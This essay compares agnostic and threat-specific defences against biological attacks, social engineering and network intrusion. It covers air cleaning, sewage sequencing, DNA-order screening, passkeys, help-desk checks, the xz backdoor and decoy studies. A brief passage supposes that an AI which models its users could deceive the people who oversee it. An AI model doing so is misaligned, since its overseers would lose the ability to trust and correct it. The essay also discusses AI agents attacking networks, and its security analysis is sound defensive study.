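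Some defences, called pathogen-agnostic, work without anyone knowing which pathogen will appear. Chlorine in tap water, for example, kills both cholera and typhoid bacteria, so the water company doesn't have to decide which to expect. A threat-specific defence, such as a vaccine, targets one pathogen or a short list. It usually works much better against those pathogens but does little or nothing against others.

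Most agnostic measures require knowing only what a pathogen can do, for example that it can travel through the air. Whoever writes a list of pathogens has to judge which ones an attacker could obtain, and perhaps which ones the attacker would prefer.

### Cleaning the air

People with a respiratory infection breathe out tiny droplets, some of which can float in a room for hours. A respirator is a tight-fitting mask that filters them out. The common N95 stops at least 95% of test particles close to the hardest size to filter, whatever the particles carry. Respirators protect people only while they wear them, and even then some air leaks in around the edges. Because of this leakage, US workplace regulators assume that a well-fitted respirator cuts the particles its wearer inhales to a tenth.

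Ventilation and filtration protect everyone in the room. Ventilation replaces indoor air with outdoor air, while filtration passes indoor air through a fine filter and returns it. Engineers measure both in air changes per hour.

Ultraviolet light can damage airborne pathogens so they can no longer infect anyone. The usual germicidal lamps can harm eyes and skin, so installers point them at the ceiling and rely on air currents to carry droplets into the light. Far-ultraviolet light has a shorter wavelength, about 222 nanometres, and barely gets through the dead outer layer of the skin, so these lamps can shine on an occupied room. In 2022 Ewan Eadie and colleagues tested them in a room-sized chamber while continuously releasing bacteria into the air. The lamps cut the airborne bacteria by 98%, as much as another 184 air changes an hour would have. Far-ultraviolet lamps also produce some ozone,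 which irritates the lungs, so the room still needs ventilation.

A simple calculation shows how far cleaner air could slow an outbreak. Suppose a building normally gets one air change an hour. If an infected person breathes out virus at a steady rate, the amount in the air settles at a level inversely proportional to the air-change rate, so five changes an hour would leave a fifth as much. Suppose also that each infected person would normally infect two others, that 70% of infections happen through shared indoor air, and that the risk of infection there is proportional to the amount of virus breathed in. If c is the share of airborne virus that remains, each person infects 2 × (0.3 + 0.7c) others.

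| Air changes per hour | Virus left in the air | Infected by each person | New cases in the tenth round, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 2 | 102,400 |
| 2.5, but only a fifth of the time | 88% on average | 1.83 | about 42,600 |
| 2.5 | 40% | 1.16 | about 440 |
| 5 | 20% | 0.88 | about 28 |

With five air changes an hour, the outbreak shrinks without anyone having to identify the virus. But the assumptions are optimistic, because every building where people infect each other would need the equipment, and a person who sits close to a patient breathes in droplets before any filter can catch them.

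### What happened in care homes

The case in the second row of the table resembles a real trial, described in CIDRAP's *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?* Researchers in Britain gave portable air purifiers to 48 care homes and compared them with 47 others. Among more than 1,100 residents, they found no evidence that the purifiers reduced winter respiratory infections. Two outside air-quality scientists estimated that the purifiers provided only one or two air changes an hour, while US guidance recommends five. The researchers counted a home as compliant if it ran its purifiers at least 20% of the time, and staff mostly kept them on the lowest setting because of the noise.

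The trial is therefore weak evidence about whether five air changes an hour would have worked. It is better evidence about what happens when busy staff get portable machines and nobody checks whether they are on.

Ceiling-directed ultraviolet lamps did slightly better in a trial in the common areas of elder care facilities. ASCP's *Germicidal UV Lights In Common Areas Of Long-Term Elder Care Facilities* (2025) reports 3.81 infections per zone in each six-week cycle with the lamps on and 4.17 with them off, a 9% difference that the researchers considered too small to count as a benefit. A secondary analysis that pooled all the cycles found 0.32 fewer infections a week. Shoubridge and Rogers emphasise a significant reduction in cumulative infections in *How ultraviolet light could reduce respiratory infection in aged care* (2026). I'd give more weight to the main comparison, because researchers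 who choose an analysis after seeing the data have more chances to find an effect.

Far-ultraviolet light has even less evidence from occupied buildings. According to a registry record, AI Analytics' *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly*, a trial with 550 participants finished in May 2025, but its results don't seem to be out. The laboratory evidence for cleaning the air is much stronger than the evidence from care homes. Equipment built into a building's ventilation might close some of that gap, since residents and staff wouldn't have to remember to switch it on.

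### Reading the sewage

Clean air can slow an outbreak before anyone notices it, but most other measures can't start until somebody does. Sewage can give an early warning because many infections leave genetic material in it, sometimes before patients see a doctor. The usual test, PCR, looks for specific stretches of DNA or RNA. *Leveraging wastewater sequencing to strengthen global public health surveillance* explains that PCR is highly sensitive but can look for only a limited set of targets, which must be chosen in advance. Metagenomic sequencing instead reads fragments of whatever genetic material is in the sample, so it can detect a pathogen nobody was looking for.

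Most of those fragments are useless for this purpose. *Sequencing the wastewater virome* cites a study in which fewer than 0.6% of the fragments matched viruses, even after the laboratory had concentrated the viruses. Most viruses in sewage infect bacteria or plants.

Sequencing's limited sensitivity is a problem in hospitals too. *Unveiling pathogens and contaminants* reports tests on blood from a patient with chronic hepatitis E. Sequencing detected the virus reliably at 1,000 international units per millilitre, but recovering nearly the whole genome required more than 50,000. The researchers concluded that sequencing can't yet replace PCR for detecting pathogens.

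A laboratory can compensate by reading more fragments, but *Advances in Wastewater-Based Epidemiology for Pandemic Surveillance* notes that high costs already limit the method's use. As a rough guide to the cost, in 2022 the manufacturer Illumina advertised a machine that could sequence a human genome for $200, or about $2 per billion letters of DNA. A laboratory that reads 300-letter fragments and wants about ten from the new virus would pay more the rarer the virus is in the sample.

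| Share of fragments from the new virus | Fragments to read | Sequencing cost per sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 100 million | $60 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 billion | $600 |
| 1 in a billion | 10 billion | $6,000 |

Daily samples from one site would cost between about $22,000 and $2.2 million a year, excluding staff and sample preparation. Making the search ten times more sensitive costs ten times as much. If infections double every four days, that added sensitivity gives about 13 more days of warning.

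The laboratory also has to recognise the fragments as a threat. Software can compare them with databases of known pathogens, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that the databases are incomplete and that some places do far less monitoring than others. A method that relies less on knowing the pathogen is to look for any sequence whose share keeps growing exponentially. This requires more than ten fragments, and people would still have to check for harmless explanations, such as a plant virus that becomes common when a vegetable is in season.

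Pandemic monitoring is promising work for a restricted system. *METAGENE-1* (Liu, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2025) describes a seven-billion-parameter model built for this purpose and trained on more than 1.5 trillion letters of DNA and RNA from human wastewater. The model has learned which sequences are usual in sewage without training on any human writing.

### Betting on a list

Threat-specific defences can achieve more than any of this when the guess is right. A vaccine allowed the world to eradicate smallpox, and the United States still stockpiles enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population. A stockpile can also help against close relatives of the pathogen it was meant for. During the mpox outbreak of 2022, doctors used a vaccine that the US government had bought for smallpox. But the government had let about 20 million earlier doses of that vaccine expire.

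Governments can't stockpile against everything, so they rank the threats. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed a bioterrorism risk assessment that ranked 28 biological agents. Experts estimated the probability of each step in an attack, such as terrorists choosing a certain target, picking a certain pathogen and obtaining it. A computer model multiplied the probabilities of the steps in each possible attack and combined the result with the estimated harm.

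A National Academies committee reviewed the assessment in 2008 and advised DHS not to base decisions on it until its problems were fixed. The committee found mathematical mistakes and models of disease far more detailed than the available data could support. It also objected to treating terrorists' decisions as random events, like natural disasters, when a terrorist can study the defences before choosing a pathogen. The committee therefore wanted the analysis to calculate the probability of each choice instead of using experts' estimates as inputs.

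In *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), five members of the committee, including Parnell and Borio, illustrated this with the attacks of 11 September 2001. They argued that the model would have multiplied a small probability that terrorists would choose the World Trade Center by a small probability that they would use planes, making the risk look insignificant. I don't think this is their best argument, because any danger looks small if analysts divide it into enough scenarios, and they can correct for that by adding up the risks of all the scenarios.

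Adding up doesn't help if the probabilities change in response to the defence. Suppose an attacker can use any one of ten pathogens, each of which would kill 1,000 people. Each vaccine prevents every death from one pathogen, while a general measure, such as cleaner air, prevents 30% of the deaths from any of them.

| Defence | Expected deaths if the choice is random | Deaths if the attacker avoids the vaccines |
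|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Four vaccines | 600 | 1,000 |
| Nine vaccines | 100 | 1,000 |
| General measure | 700 | 700 |
| Four vaccines and the general measure | 420 | 700 |

If the attacker's choice is modelled as random, nine vaccines save an expected 900 lives, but they save nobody if the attacker knows about the stockpile and picks the tenth pathogen. Vaccines can still help, because some pathogens are deadlier than others. If four of the ten would each kill 1,000 people and the other six only 100 each, vaccines against those four would cut the worst case from 1,000 deaths to 100. A list is therefore most useful when it covers the attacker's most harmful options and leaves only much weaker ones. Biologists can judge how deadly a pathogen is, and how hard it is to obtain, without knowing what any particular group wants.

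Parnell and colleagues proposed replacing the experts' probabilities with models that calculate the attacker's best choice, including the three-decision calculation used for power grids, which co-author Gerald Brown had helped to develop. Such models still need an assumption about the attacker's goal.

### What changed after the review

DHS (2008) answered a draft of the committee's report with its own technical review, and later said it was responding to most of the recommendations. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) called that response "incremental". DHS still represented intelligent attackers with estimated probabilities, and the model was so complicated that only the contractor that built it could run it.

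The Department of Health and Human Services, which buys vaccines and drugs for such emergencies, had declined to rely on either the 2006 or the 2008 assessment. It had received the results as a document, without the software or the underlying data, so its staff couldn't test other assumptions. They wanted, for example, to group all the outcomes in which patients would need help breathing, because the same preparations could then cover a range of agents. A ranking of individual pathogens didn't let them do this.

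Other planners also made little use of the assessments. GAO's *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risk Assessments* (2012), an audit for Congress, found that DHS had spent at least $70 million on more than 20 assessments since 2004, but that the assessments had directly informed only two of its 12 response plans. For two of the others, officials didn't know the assessments existed. The auditors recommended written guidance on when to use them. DHS agreed, but in 2016 it put the guidance on indefinite hold, and the auditors closed the recommendation as not implemented.

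### Screening orders for DNA

Lists are also used to prevent attacks. Researchers commonly buy custom DNA from companies, many of which screen orders against lists of dangerous sequences. Some also check whether the customer has a legitimate reason to buy.

Screening began as a voluntary practice. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) traces how it became a subject of US executive and legislative action, and suggests that foreign companies may adopt it to keep access to the US market. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the new US policy applies to federally funded science, and covering everyone else would require Congress to act.

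*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out what Sentinel Bio, which works on reducing biological risks, hopes to see by 2030. More than 80% of DNA providers would screen both orders and customers, and 90% would correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Legitimate customers would still get DNA cheaply and easily. Sentinel Bio also wants to keep it unclear which providers might let a bad order through. With 80% coverage, a buyer who picks a provider at random will probably face a check, but a buyer who knows the gaps can avoid one. Keeping the gaps secret therefore gives some of the protection that the electricity company got from its randomly moving guard.

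The lists and the software also need updating as technology changes. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested screening software on AI-designed variants of proteins of concern, and the software missed thousands of them. Horvitz writes in *The Paraphrase Project* that the researchers worked with four DNA synthesis companies to test the software and develop patches. GlobalSpec reports that the updated tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences in a second trial. The variants existed only as computer predictions, so nobody knows how the proteins would behave in reality.

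The researchers found and reduced this weakness without knowing who might exploit it. They needed to know what design tools can produce, which is capability knowledge. But the result also shows that a list can become outdated even if nobody removes an entry or makes a mistake. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said that existing software screens for known proteins of concern, and that predicting which new ones people might create is a significant challenge.

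A restricted system could help with that prediction because it is about proteins. People or a separate system would have to check customers, because that means judging whether a person's reasons are genuine.

### Breadth and strength

Agnostic defences also rely on assumptions that an attacker who knows about them might exploit. Cleaner indoor air doesn't stop diseases that spread through food, water or insects, and sewage monitoring can't detect a pathogen that doesn't reach the sampled sewers in sufficient quantity. But an attacker who avoids airborne spread gives up one of the fastest ways for a disease to travel between people, and has to deal with older agnostic defences such as chlorination and cooking. As with the vaccines, the defence is useful if it leaves the attacker with worse options.

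The assumption that people will cooperate seems to me the more serious weakness, judging by the care homes. Predicting whether staff will leave a noisy purifier running requires a model of the people being protected, though not of the attacker. People can also turn what they learn into an engineering requirement. A restricted system could design a quieter machine if it were asked for five air changes an hour at no more than 35 decibels, without knowing who had complained about the old one.

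Threat-specific measures can be effective where agnostic ones often aren't, but they take time to develop. Governments and vaccine developers aim to have vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a new pandemic threat. If each round of infection takes four days, that is 25 rounds. If each infected person infected two others, the number of new cases per round would grow about 33 million times over that period, assuming there were enough people left to infect. If each infected 1.16 others on average, the figure for 2.5 air changes an hour in the earlier table, it would grow about 41 times. A measure too weak to stop the outbreak could therefore still leave most people uninfected when the vaccine arrived, and earlier detection would let work on the vaccine begin sooner.

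The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) argues that the structure of the present system prevents it from detecting and responding to certain classes of threat. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) covers DNA screening, monitoring, tracing attacks to their source, and emergency response in a single strategy. Whether resilience deters anyone depends on what the attacker wants, but monitoring and emergency response also help against natural outbreaks.

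I would fund clean air and sewage monitoring first, then add vaccines against the few pathogens that could do the most damage. An AI that designs vaccines or predicts dangerous proteins needs detailed knowledge of biology that somebody could misuse, even if it has no model of people. Designing filters and lamps requires knowledge of how droplets move and how light damages genetic material, so developers of an AI for that work could remove most of its knowledge of dangerous pathogens along with its models of people.

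## What can a defence that ignores minds do when the attack goes through people?

Social engineering means attacking a system by deceiving or pressuring the people who use or run it. An attacker might get staff to switch off an air purifier, or get an employee to reveal a strong password, and the defence then no longer works. Some of these attacks fail even when the victim believes everything the attacker says. Still, this seems to be the hardest case for a defender who doesn't model people, because a skilled attacker predicts what a receptionist or an accountant will believe.

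### How many breaches involve people?

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 breaches from November 2024 to October 2025 and finds a "human element" in 62% of them. Help Net Security's article on an earlier edition, *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2024), explains that the term means somebody made a mistake or fell for social engineering. JD Supra notes that Verizon excludes insiders who deliberately misuse their access, because it wants to measure what better security awareness could affect.

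Deception plays a part in far fewer than 62% of breaches. For the 2025 edition, when the total was 60%, DomainTools lists abuse of passwords and other credentials in 32% of breaches, social engineering in 23%, errors in 14% and contact with malware in 7%, with some overlap. The 2026 edition also includes figures on how attackers first got in, which exclude errors and insider misuse. Attackers used phishing, a message that lures people into giving away a login or opening something harmful, in 16% of breaches. They used pretexting, which means keeping up a false story in a live conversation, often by phone, in another 6%. They exploited software vulnerabilities in 31%.

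AI has made the deception easier. In late 2024 Fred Heiding and colleagues sent phishing emails to 101 volunteers. Personalised emails researched and written by an AI had a click rate of 54%, the same as emails by human experts, compared with 12% for generic phishing emails. Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid reported in 2025 that listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real person about 80% of the time.

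The effect on breaches is less clear. Anthropic gave Verizon data on 793 people it had caught misusing its models between March 2025 and February 2026. Phishing accounted for 44% of the break-in techniques they sought help with, yet its share of breaches has barely changed in years. Verizon suggests that better-written emails may not fool organisations more often. A steady share is weak evidence for this, because phishing breaches could have increased at the same rate as other kinds of breach, and all the breaches happened before the release of today's strongest models.

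### A login that a deceived user can't give away

A user who can type a password into a real website can also type it into a fake one. A one-time code from a phone doesn't solve this, because a fake login page can collect both the password and the code, and the attacker's program can pass them to the real site before the code expires.

NIST therefore doesn't count any code that people type in as phishing-resistant. It reserves the term for logins that keep secrets from an impostor "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant", the claimant being the person who logs in. Security keys, small devices that plug into a computer, meet this standard. So do passkeys, which store the same kind of credential on a phone or laptop. Both use WebAuthn, a standard set out in W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), which lets only the website that created a credential use it. The process, part of which WorkOS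 describes in more detail, works like this:

1. When the user registers, the device creates a pair of cryptographic keys for that website alone. The website stores the public key, and the device keeps the private one.
2. At each login, the website sends a fresh random number, called a challenge.
3. The browser compares the website name in the request with the address it is actually connected to. A page at login.example.com may ask for the key to example.com, but a page at examp1e.com may not.
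4. The user touches the device, which signs the challenge together with the address that the browser saw.
5. The website checks the signature with the public key. It rejects the login if the challenge is old or the address is wrong.

Suppose an attacker hosts a perfect copy of example.com's login page at examp1e.com and relays a challenge from the real site. The browser blocks the copy's request if it is for the example.com key, and the device has no key for examp1e.com. Even a user who is completely convinced and wants to help can't read the private key out over the phone, because they have never seen it.

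This is a worst-case guarantee against fake login pages, however persuasive they are. The designers needed to know only what attackers can do, namely copy pages, register similar names and relay messages. The guarantee assumes that the browser behaves correctly and that no attacker has obtained a certificate in the real site's name. NIST considers it safer to tie the login to the specific encrypted connection, because that works even if an attacker has such a certificate.

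Google began requiring security keys for all its employees in early 2017. KrebsOnSecurity (2018) reports that by July 2018 the company had no reported or confirmed takeovers of work accounts among more than 85,000 people, who had previously used one-time codes. A basic key cost $20, so one for each employee would have cost about $1.7 million at the retail price. Google didn't run a controlled trial, and its count can't include takeovers that nobody noticed. Still, some of the 85,000 very likely fell for a fake page in that year and a half, and the keys probably protected many of them.

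Attackers can still try to get around the key. Sakimura (2025), in *On NIST SP800-63-4 and the Binding Level of Assurance and account hijack*, points out that NIST's new standard lets a user who has logged in by a weaker method add a stronger one. An attacker who steals a password could therefore register their own key. Engineers can prevent this by requiring the old key, or equally strong proof of identity, before anyone adds a new one.

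A deceived user can also do the damage directly. In a ClickFix attack, a web page shows a fake check that the visitor is human, with instructions to paste a command into their computer that downloads malware. No login takes place, so a security key doesn't help. The company can instead block such commands on ordinary employees' computers, which again works whether or not the employee recognises the trick.

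### Training at a California hospital system

Many organisations rely on teaching employees to recognise deception. Ho, Mirian and colleagues tested such training on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health in 2023 (*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, 2025). The hospital system sent each employee one simulated phishing email a month for eight months, using ten different emails in all.

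The researchers randomly divided the employees into five groups. In the control group, anyone who clicked on the link saw a "page not found" error. In the other four, anyone who clicked saw training material. This was either a page to read or an interactive exercise, and its content was either general or about the email they had just fallen for. The table shows the average results of the four trained groups for some of the emails.

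| Subject of the simulated email | Clicked, control group | Clicked, trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Document to sign | 11.1% | 10.0% |
| Traffic violation | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| New dress code | 30.0% | 27.1% |
| New vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |
| Average of all ten emails | 13.8% | 12.0% |

About 138 of every thousand employees without training would click on an average email, compared with 120 of every thousand with training, and an attacker may need only one click. Click rates depended far more on the email than on the training. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once. The hospital also ran a compulsory annual course, which made no detectable difference. People who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who were overdue.

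Most employees hardly looked at the material. Over half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking later, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Employees who completed several non-interactive pages did worse with each one, perhaps because only those who kept clicking had the chance to complete several.

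Ho and colleagues measured clicks, not stolen accounts, so their results can't be compared directly with Google's. Training works only if the employee remembers it at the right moment, whereas a security key also protects a distracted employee. UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* reports that the researchers recommend two-factor authentication and password managers that fill in a password only on the correct website. These password managers check the website for the user, as passkeys do, but the user can still copy the password out by hand.

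### Help desks and payments

A company's help desk can usually cancel an employee's lost security key and register a new one. An attacker who convinces the help desk that they are that employee can therefore get their own key registered, without having to defeat the original.

In April 2025 attackers got into the systems of the British retailer Marks & Spencer. Its chairman later told members of parliament that they had impersonated a particular person, using that person's details, and that a third party was involved. According to press reports, the attackers persuaded an outsourced help desk to reset a password. The company stopped taking online orders for more than six weeks and expected the attack to reduce its profit by about £300 million.

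A second approver might have helped, provided they checked the caller's identity separately. Suppose a caller can fool one help-desk agent in ten. If two agents check separately, the caller should fool both only about once in a hundred attempts. If the second agent just reads the first one's notes, the figure may stay close to one in ten, because both are relying on the same lie. As with the two water pumps, multiplying the rates is valid only if the failures are independent.

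A better rule requires a second check through a channel that the caller doesn't control. The employee might have to show a badge in person, or the help-desk agent might have to call the employee's manager, on a number the company already had, to confirm the request. The software should also block the reset until this check is complete, because a rule in a manual depends on the agent's vigilance, just as a password depends on the user's. In a lawsuit filed in July 2025, the American company Clorox alleges that agents at its contractor Cognizant reset passwords for an attacker in 2023 without making the agreed identity checks. Cognizant disputes responsibility.

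Verizon describes attackers who sign an employee up for a flood of spam, then pose as the help desk in a chat message and offer to fix the problem if the employee will share control of the computer. The attack uses approved software and no malicious code, so antivirus software has little to detect. A company can block chat requests from outside and let only its own technicians take remote control, without teaching anyone to recognise a false offer of help.

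Independent checks can also protect payments. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, an engineering firm, paid out about $25 million after a video call in which AI had generated the other participants, including the finance chief. A payment system could refuse to send money to a new account until a second employee had called the supposed requester on a number from the company's records. This check wouldn't depend on anyone spotting the fake. It can still fail if a thief has persuaded the phone company to move that number to another phone. KrebsOnSecurity describes thieves using this trick to intercept login codes.

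Judging human communications can also help. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview helped a bank detect and stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. The attacker had taken over a customer's email account and made spoof phone calls. Anthropic doesn't say what the model examined, but the fraud consisted of messages and calls from someone posing as a customer, which a system that doesn't model people would struggle to judge. A call to the customer's recorded number might have stopped the transfer too, but every such call takes staff time and delays an honest customer, so it helps a bank to know which requests look suspicious. One success doesn't show how many frauds the model would miss or how many honest customers it would wrongly flag.

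### Insiders and a patient volunteer

An insider already has authorised access. Just under 4% of the breaches in Verizon's data involved deliberate misuse of such access. The motive was money in 33% of those cases and convenience in 60%, as when an employee emails company files to a personal account to work from home.

Two-person approval works well against an insider who wants to copy the whole customer database, provided the second person examines the request. It doesn't stop two insiders who work together, or one who takes only the records they need for their job. Verizon recommends reviewing the recent activity of people with sensitive access when they leave, a simple check that has caught numerous breaches. Somebody had to learn that departing employees take data in order to design the check, but running it requires only a leaving date and a log.

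Verizon also suggests considering which employees an outsider could blackmail. It cites data from the security company NetClean, in which about one in 500 employees had opened compromising material on a work computer. Predicting who would give in takes a detailed model of the person, but defenders have less need to predict this if no employee can do serious harm alone.

The xz backdoor of 2024 is a harder case. The compression library xz is part of most versions of Linux, and for years a volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it almost alone. From 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan sent him useful improvements. Other accounts, which may have belonged to the same attacker, complained that Collin was too slow and pressed him to accept help. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and in February 2024 released a version with a hidden backdoor. The backdoor would have let the holder of a secret key run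 commands on many Linux servers through their remote login service.

If every change had needed two approvals, Jia Tan could have given one and Collin would have had to give the other. Collin had reason to trust Jia Tan after more than two years of good work. Jia Tan had also hidden the malicious code in compressed test files, which reviewers can't read directly. An attacker with several false identities might even have supplied both approvals, because an online project often can't check that two accounts belong to two people.

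Rules about the software might have helped more. The released version contained a build instruction that was missing from the project's public source code. A rule that an automatic system must build every release from the public source would have forced Jia Tan to put that instruction where others could see it. A second rule could have kept test files from affecting the finished program. Neither rule would have guaranteed catching the backdoor, and a patient attacker might have found a way to satisfy both. But a restricted system could check thousands of libraries for unexplained differences between source and release without forming any opinion of their maintainers.

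Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor without suspecting Jia Tan. In March 2024 he noticed remote logins taking about half a second longer than they should, and he traced the delay to xz. Most Linux servers had not yet received the backdoored version. A system that models people might have detected the pressure on Collin sooner, but open-source maintainers often hear from impatient strangers, and nearly all of them mean no harm.

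### Knowledge of users and knowledge of attackers

Many of the rules above require knowing how the people who must follow them behave, but none requires predicting what a particular attacker will do or knowing how to exploit attackers' biases. Designers of a login system, for example, need to know that people overlook a wrong letter in an address, lose their devices and resent slow logins. If half the staff leave their security keys at home, the company will soon allow an easier way to log in.

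Google studied the usability of security keys before it made them compulsory. *Security Keys*, by Lang, Czeskis and colleagues, reports on two years of use that began inside the company, and measures user satisfaction as well as security. CyberScoop reports that Google had more than 50,000 employees at the time, and that the researchers concluded the keys offered the strongest security with the best mix of usability and ease of deployment. Stronger protection can still be irritating. When Brian Krebs of KrebsOnSecurity turned on Google's strictest settings, his usual email program stopped working.

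A ban on human models excludes knowledge of users as well as attackers. A restricted system could invent WebAuthn's exchange of signatures, but it couldn't predict that a hospital employee would close a training page within ten seconds. As with the noisy air purifiers, people would have to run the trials and give the system only the resulting requirements, such as a login that takes one touch and no typing. The system would still learn a little about its users from each round of trials, but far less than it would from thousands of recorded choices, from which it could learn to predict people.

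Letting the defence model users' minds could be more dangerous than letting it model attackers' minds, even though users are not the enemy. The users of a company's login system may include the people who oversee its AI, and to deceive them, the AI would need a model of which messages they believe.

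## Do defences that deceive attackers work, and what must they know?

Defenders can also deceive attackers, by putting a fake server on a network or a fake password in a real file and waiting for an intruder to try it. This kind of defence seems to depend more than any other on a model of the attacker, because it works only if attackers fall for the trick.

A honeypot is a system that exists only to attract attackers. Decoy hosts are fake machines scattered among the real ones, and often do little more than answer network scans. A honeytoken is a planted piece of data, such as a fake credential. *PHANTOM* (2026) credits Lance Spitzner with formalising honeytokens, and Ari Juels and Ronald Rivest with a version for password databases. In their scheme, the server stores several possible passwords for each user, and only a separate computer stores the record of which is real. Anyone who steals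 the database and logs in with a false password sets off an alarm.

### Tripwires and lures

A defence that deceives attackers can work as a tripwire or a lure, and a single fake password can be both. No legitimate user has a reason to touch a tripwire, so any contact with it is a warning. A lure works because the attacker finds it believable or tempting and goes for it instead of something real.

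Working out how often a tripwire will catch someone takes no psychology. Suppose an intruder finds m real credentials and k planted ones, can't tell them apart, and tries one at random. According to *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026), the chance of detection is

k / (m + k) × (1 − β)

where β is the chance that the alarm fails. With three real credentials, nine planted ones and a reliable alarm, the chance is 75%. An intruder who tries two of the twelve will set off the alarm about 95% of the time. If something gives away which credentials are real, the chance can fall to zero, so the fakes have to match the real ones in length, format and mix of characters. A program can learn these patterns from the credentials themselves.

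An intruder who picks at random among k fakes and m real items chooses a fake with probability k / (m + k), and a lure raises that probability. A file called "passwords_2023.txt" works as a lure if intruders tend to open whatever stands out, and predicting that requires knowing how intruders behave.

### The Tularosa study

*The Tularosa Study* (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues) describes an experiment with more than 130 professional red-teamers, whom organisations hire to attack their own networks. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analyses the results of 123 of them. Each spent a day attacking a private copy of a simulated network with 50 real machines. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups, which differed in whether the network also contained 50 decoys and whether participants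 read a warning that "There may be deception on the network." The decoys answered scans much as real machines do but resisted every exploit.

| | Neither | Warning only | Decoys only | Decoys and warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 35 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Successful exploits reported per person | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Alerts per person from EternalBlue, a well-known Windows exploit, against real machines | 3.87 | 3.82 | 2.90 | 0.87 |
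| Minutes until the first decoy alert | – | – | 20.6 | 11.7 |
| People who tried to log in to a decoy | – | – | 22 | 11 |

People who faced decoys reported significantly fewer successes. (The paper gives a combined average of 1.4 for the two decoy groups, which doesn't fit its separate figures for each group.) Everyone who faced decoys set off a decoy alert before reporting a successful exploit against a real machine. This strongly supports using decoys as tripwires, though it isn't very surprising, because anyone who scans the whole network touches every decoy. Nobody was defending the network, so the experiment doesn't show how many attacks a quick response would have stopped.

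The decoys also wasted the attackers' time. Decoys' addresses appeared in 52% of the commands that contained a machine's address. But half of the machines were decoys, so an attacker who picked targets at random would have targeted decoys about as often. The comparison is rough because attackers choose machines that look vulnerable and retry attacks that fail. Still, it suggests that the decoys diverted attackers mainly because they were numerous and hard to tell from real machines.

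The warning alone had no statistically significant effect, so the drop from 8.4 to 4.8 successes could be due to chance. A few people did blame their failures on deception that wasn't there, and one wrote that the network was "filled with deception". The researchers suspect that their simulated network had too few of the ordinary faults that a nervous attacker might mistake for a trap.

Combining decoys with a warning seems to have worked better. Participants who got both touched a decoy sooner, perhaps because they went looking for the deception, and made the fewest detected EternalBlue attacks on real machines. Only one participant correctly identified any decoys, and that person also mistook several real machines for fakes. The smaller differences between groups deserve some caution, because Ferguson-Walter and colleagues compared many measures and left out the non-significant results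 for lack of space. But decoys can evidently keep working after the defender admits to using deception.

*The Moonraker Study*, a second experiment by Shade, Rogers and colleagues, put the deception on the attacked computers themselves. The deception prevented participants from completing a particular data theft and left them more confused and surprised.

### Attacking the attacker's biases

Kimberly Ferguson-Walter went on to manage ReSCIND (Reimagining Security with Cyberpsychology-Informed Network Defenses), a programme that relies much more heavily on psychology. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, began it in 2023. According to IARPA's *ReSCIND*, the programme's teams build sensors that infer an attacker's biases from ordinary network data, and triggers that provoke those biases to waste the attacker's time. Building them takes a far more detailed model of people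 than the three weights that predicted choices in the patrol games. The programme has run more than 20 studies with human participants.

*Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (Beltz, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 61 people who had passed a hacking test each spent two days trying to steal data from a simulated company. The company's network had 38 machines, 13 of them on the route to the valuable targets. For 41 participants, the researchers had planted triggers for cognitive biases along the way. One trigger played on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. The intruder found notes, apparently left by an earlier attacker, that offered a quick but risky set of credentials and a slower, more reliable exploit. An intruder who hates losing time should choose the credentials.

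In the main comparison, the control group aimed 67.8% of their commands at machines on the route, compared with 49.5% for the group facing triggers. The control group also got further into the network, but the p-value of 0.0495 was only just below the usual threshold of 0.05, and most participants never got past the second of 12 stages. Some triggers had no clear effect, including accounts whose names falsely suggested administrator rights.

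The control network contained none of the planted material, so the experiment compares bias-based deception with no deception at all. Fake credentials designed without any theory of loss aversion might have diverted intruders just as well. A third group, facing the same number of plain decoys in the same places, would show whether the use of loss aversion adds anything. GrammaTech, which led another ReSCIND team, also cautions in *The Cyberpsychology of Hackers* that general psychological principles may not all hold in digital environments.

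### When the attacker is an AI agent

Deception may work against AI agents as well as humans, which would mean it doesn't depend on human biases alone. *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a white paper from the security company Horizon3.ai, summarises a study by Prinos, Brush and Denton that compared 21 language models with 47 human red-teamers from an earlier experiment. The models looked at items such as file listings and web requests and marked what they would attack. They fell for traps 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for the humans. When a model identified a trap in its written reasoning, it still chose to attack it 73% of the time.

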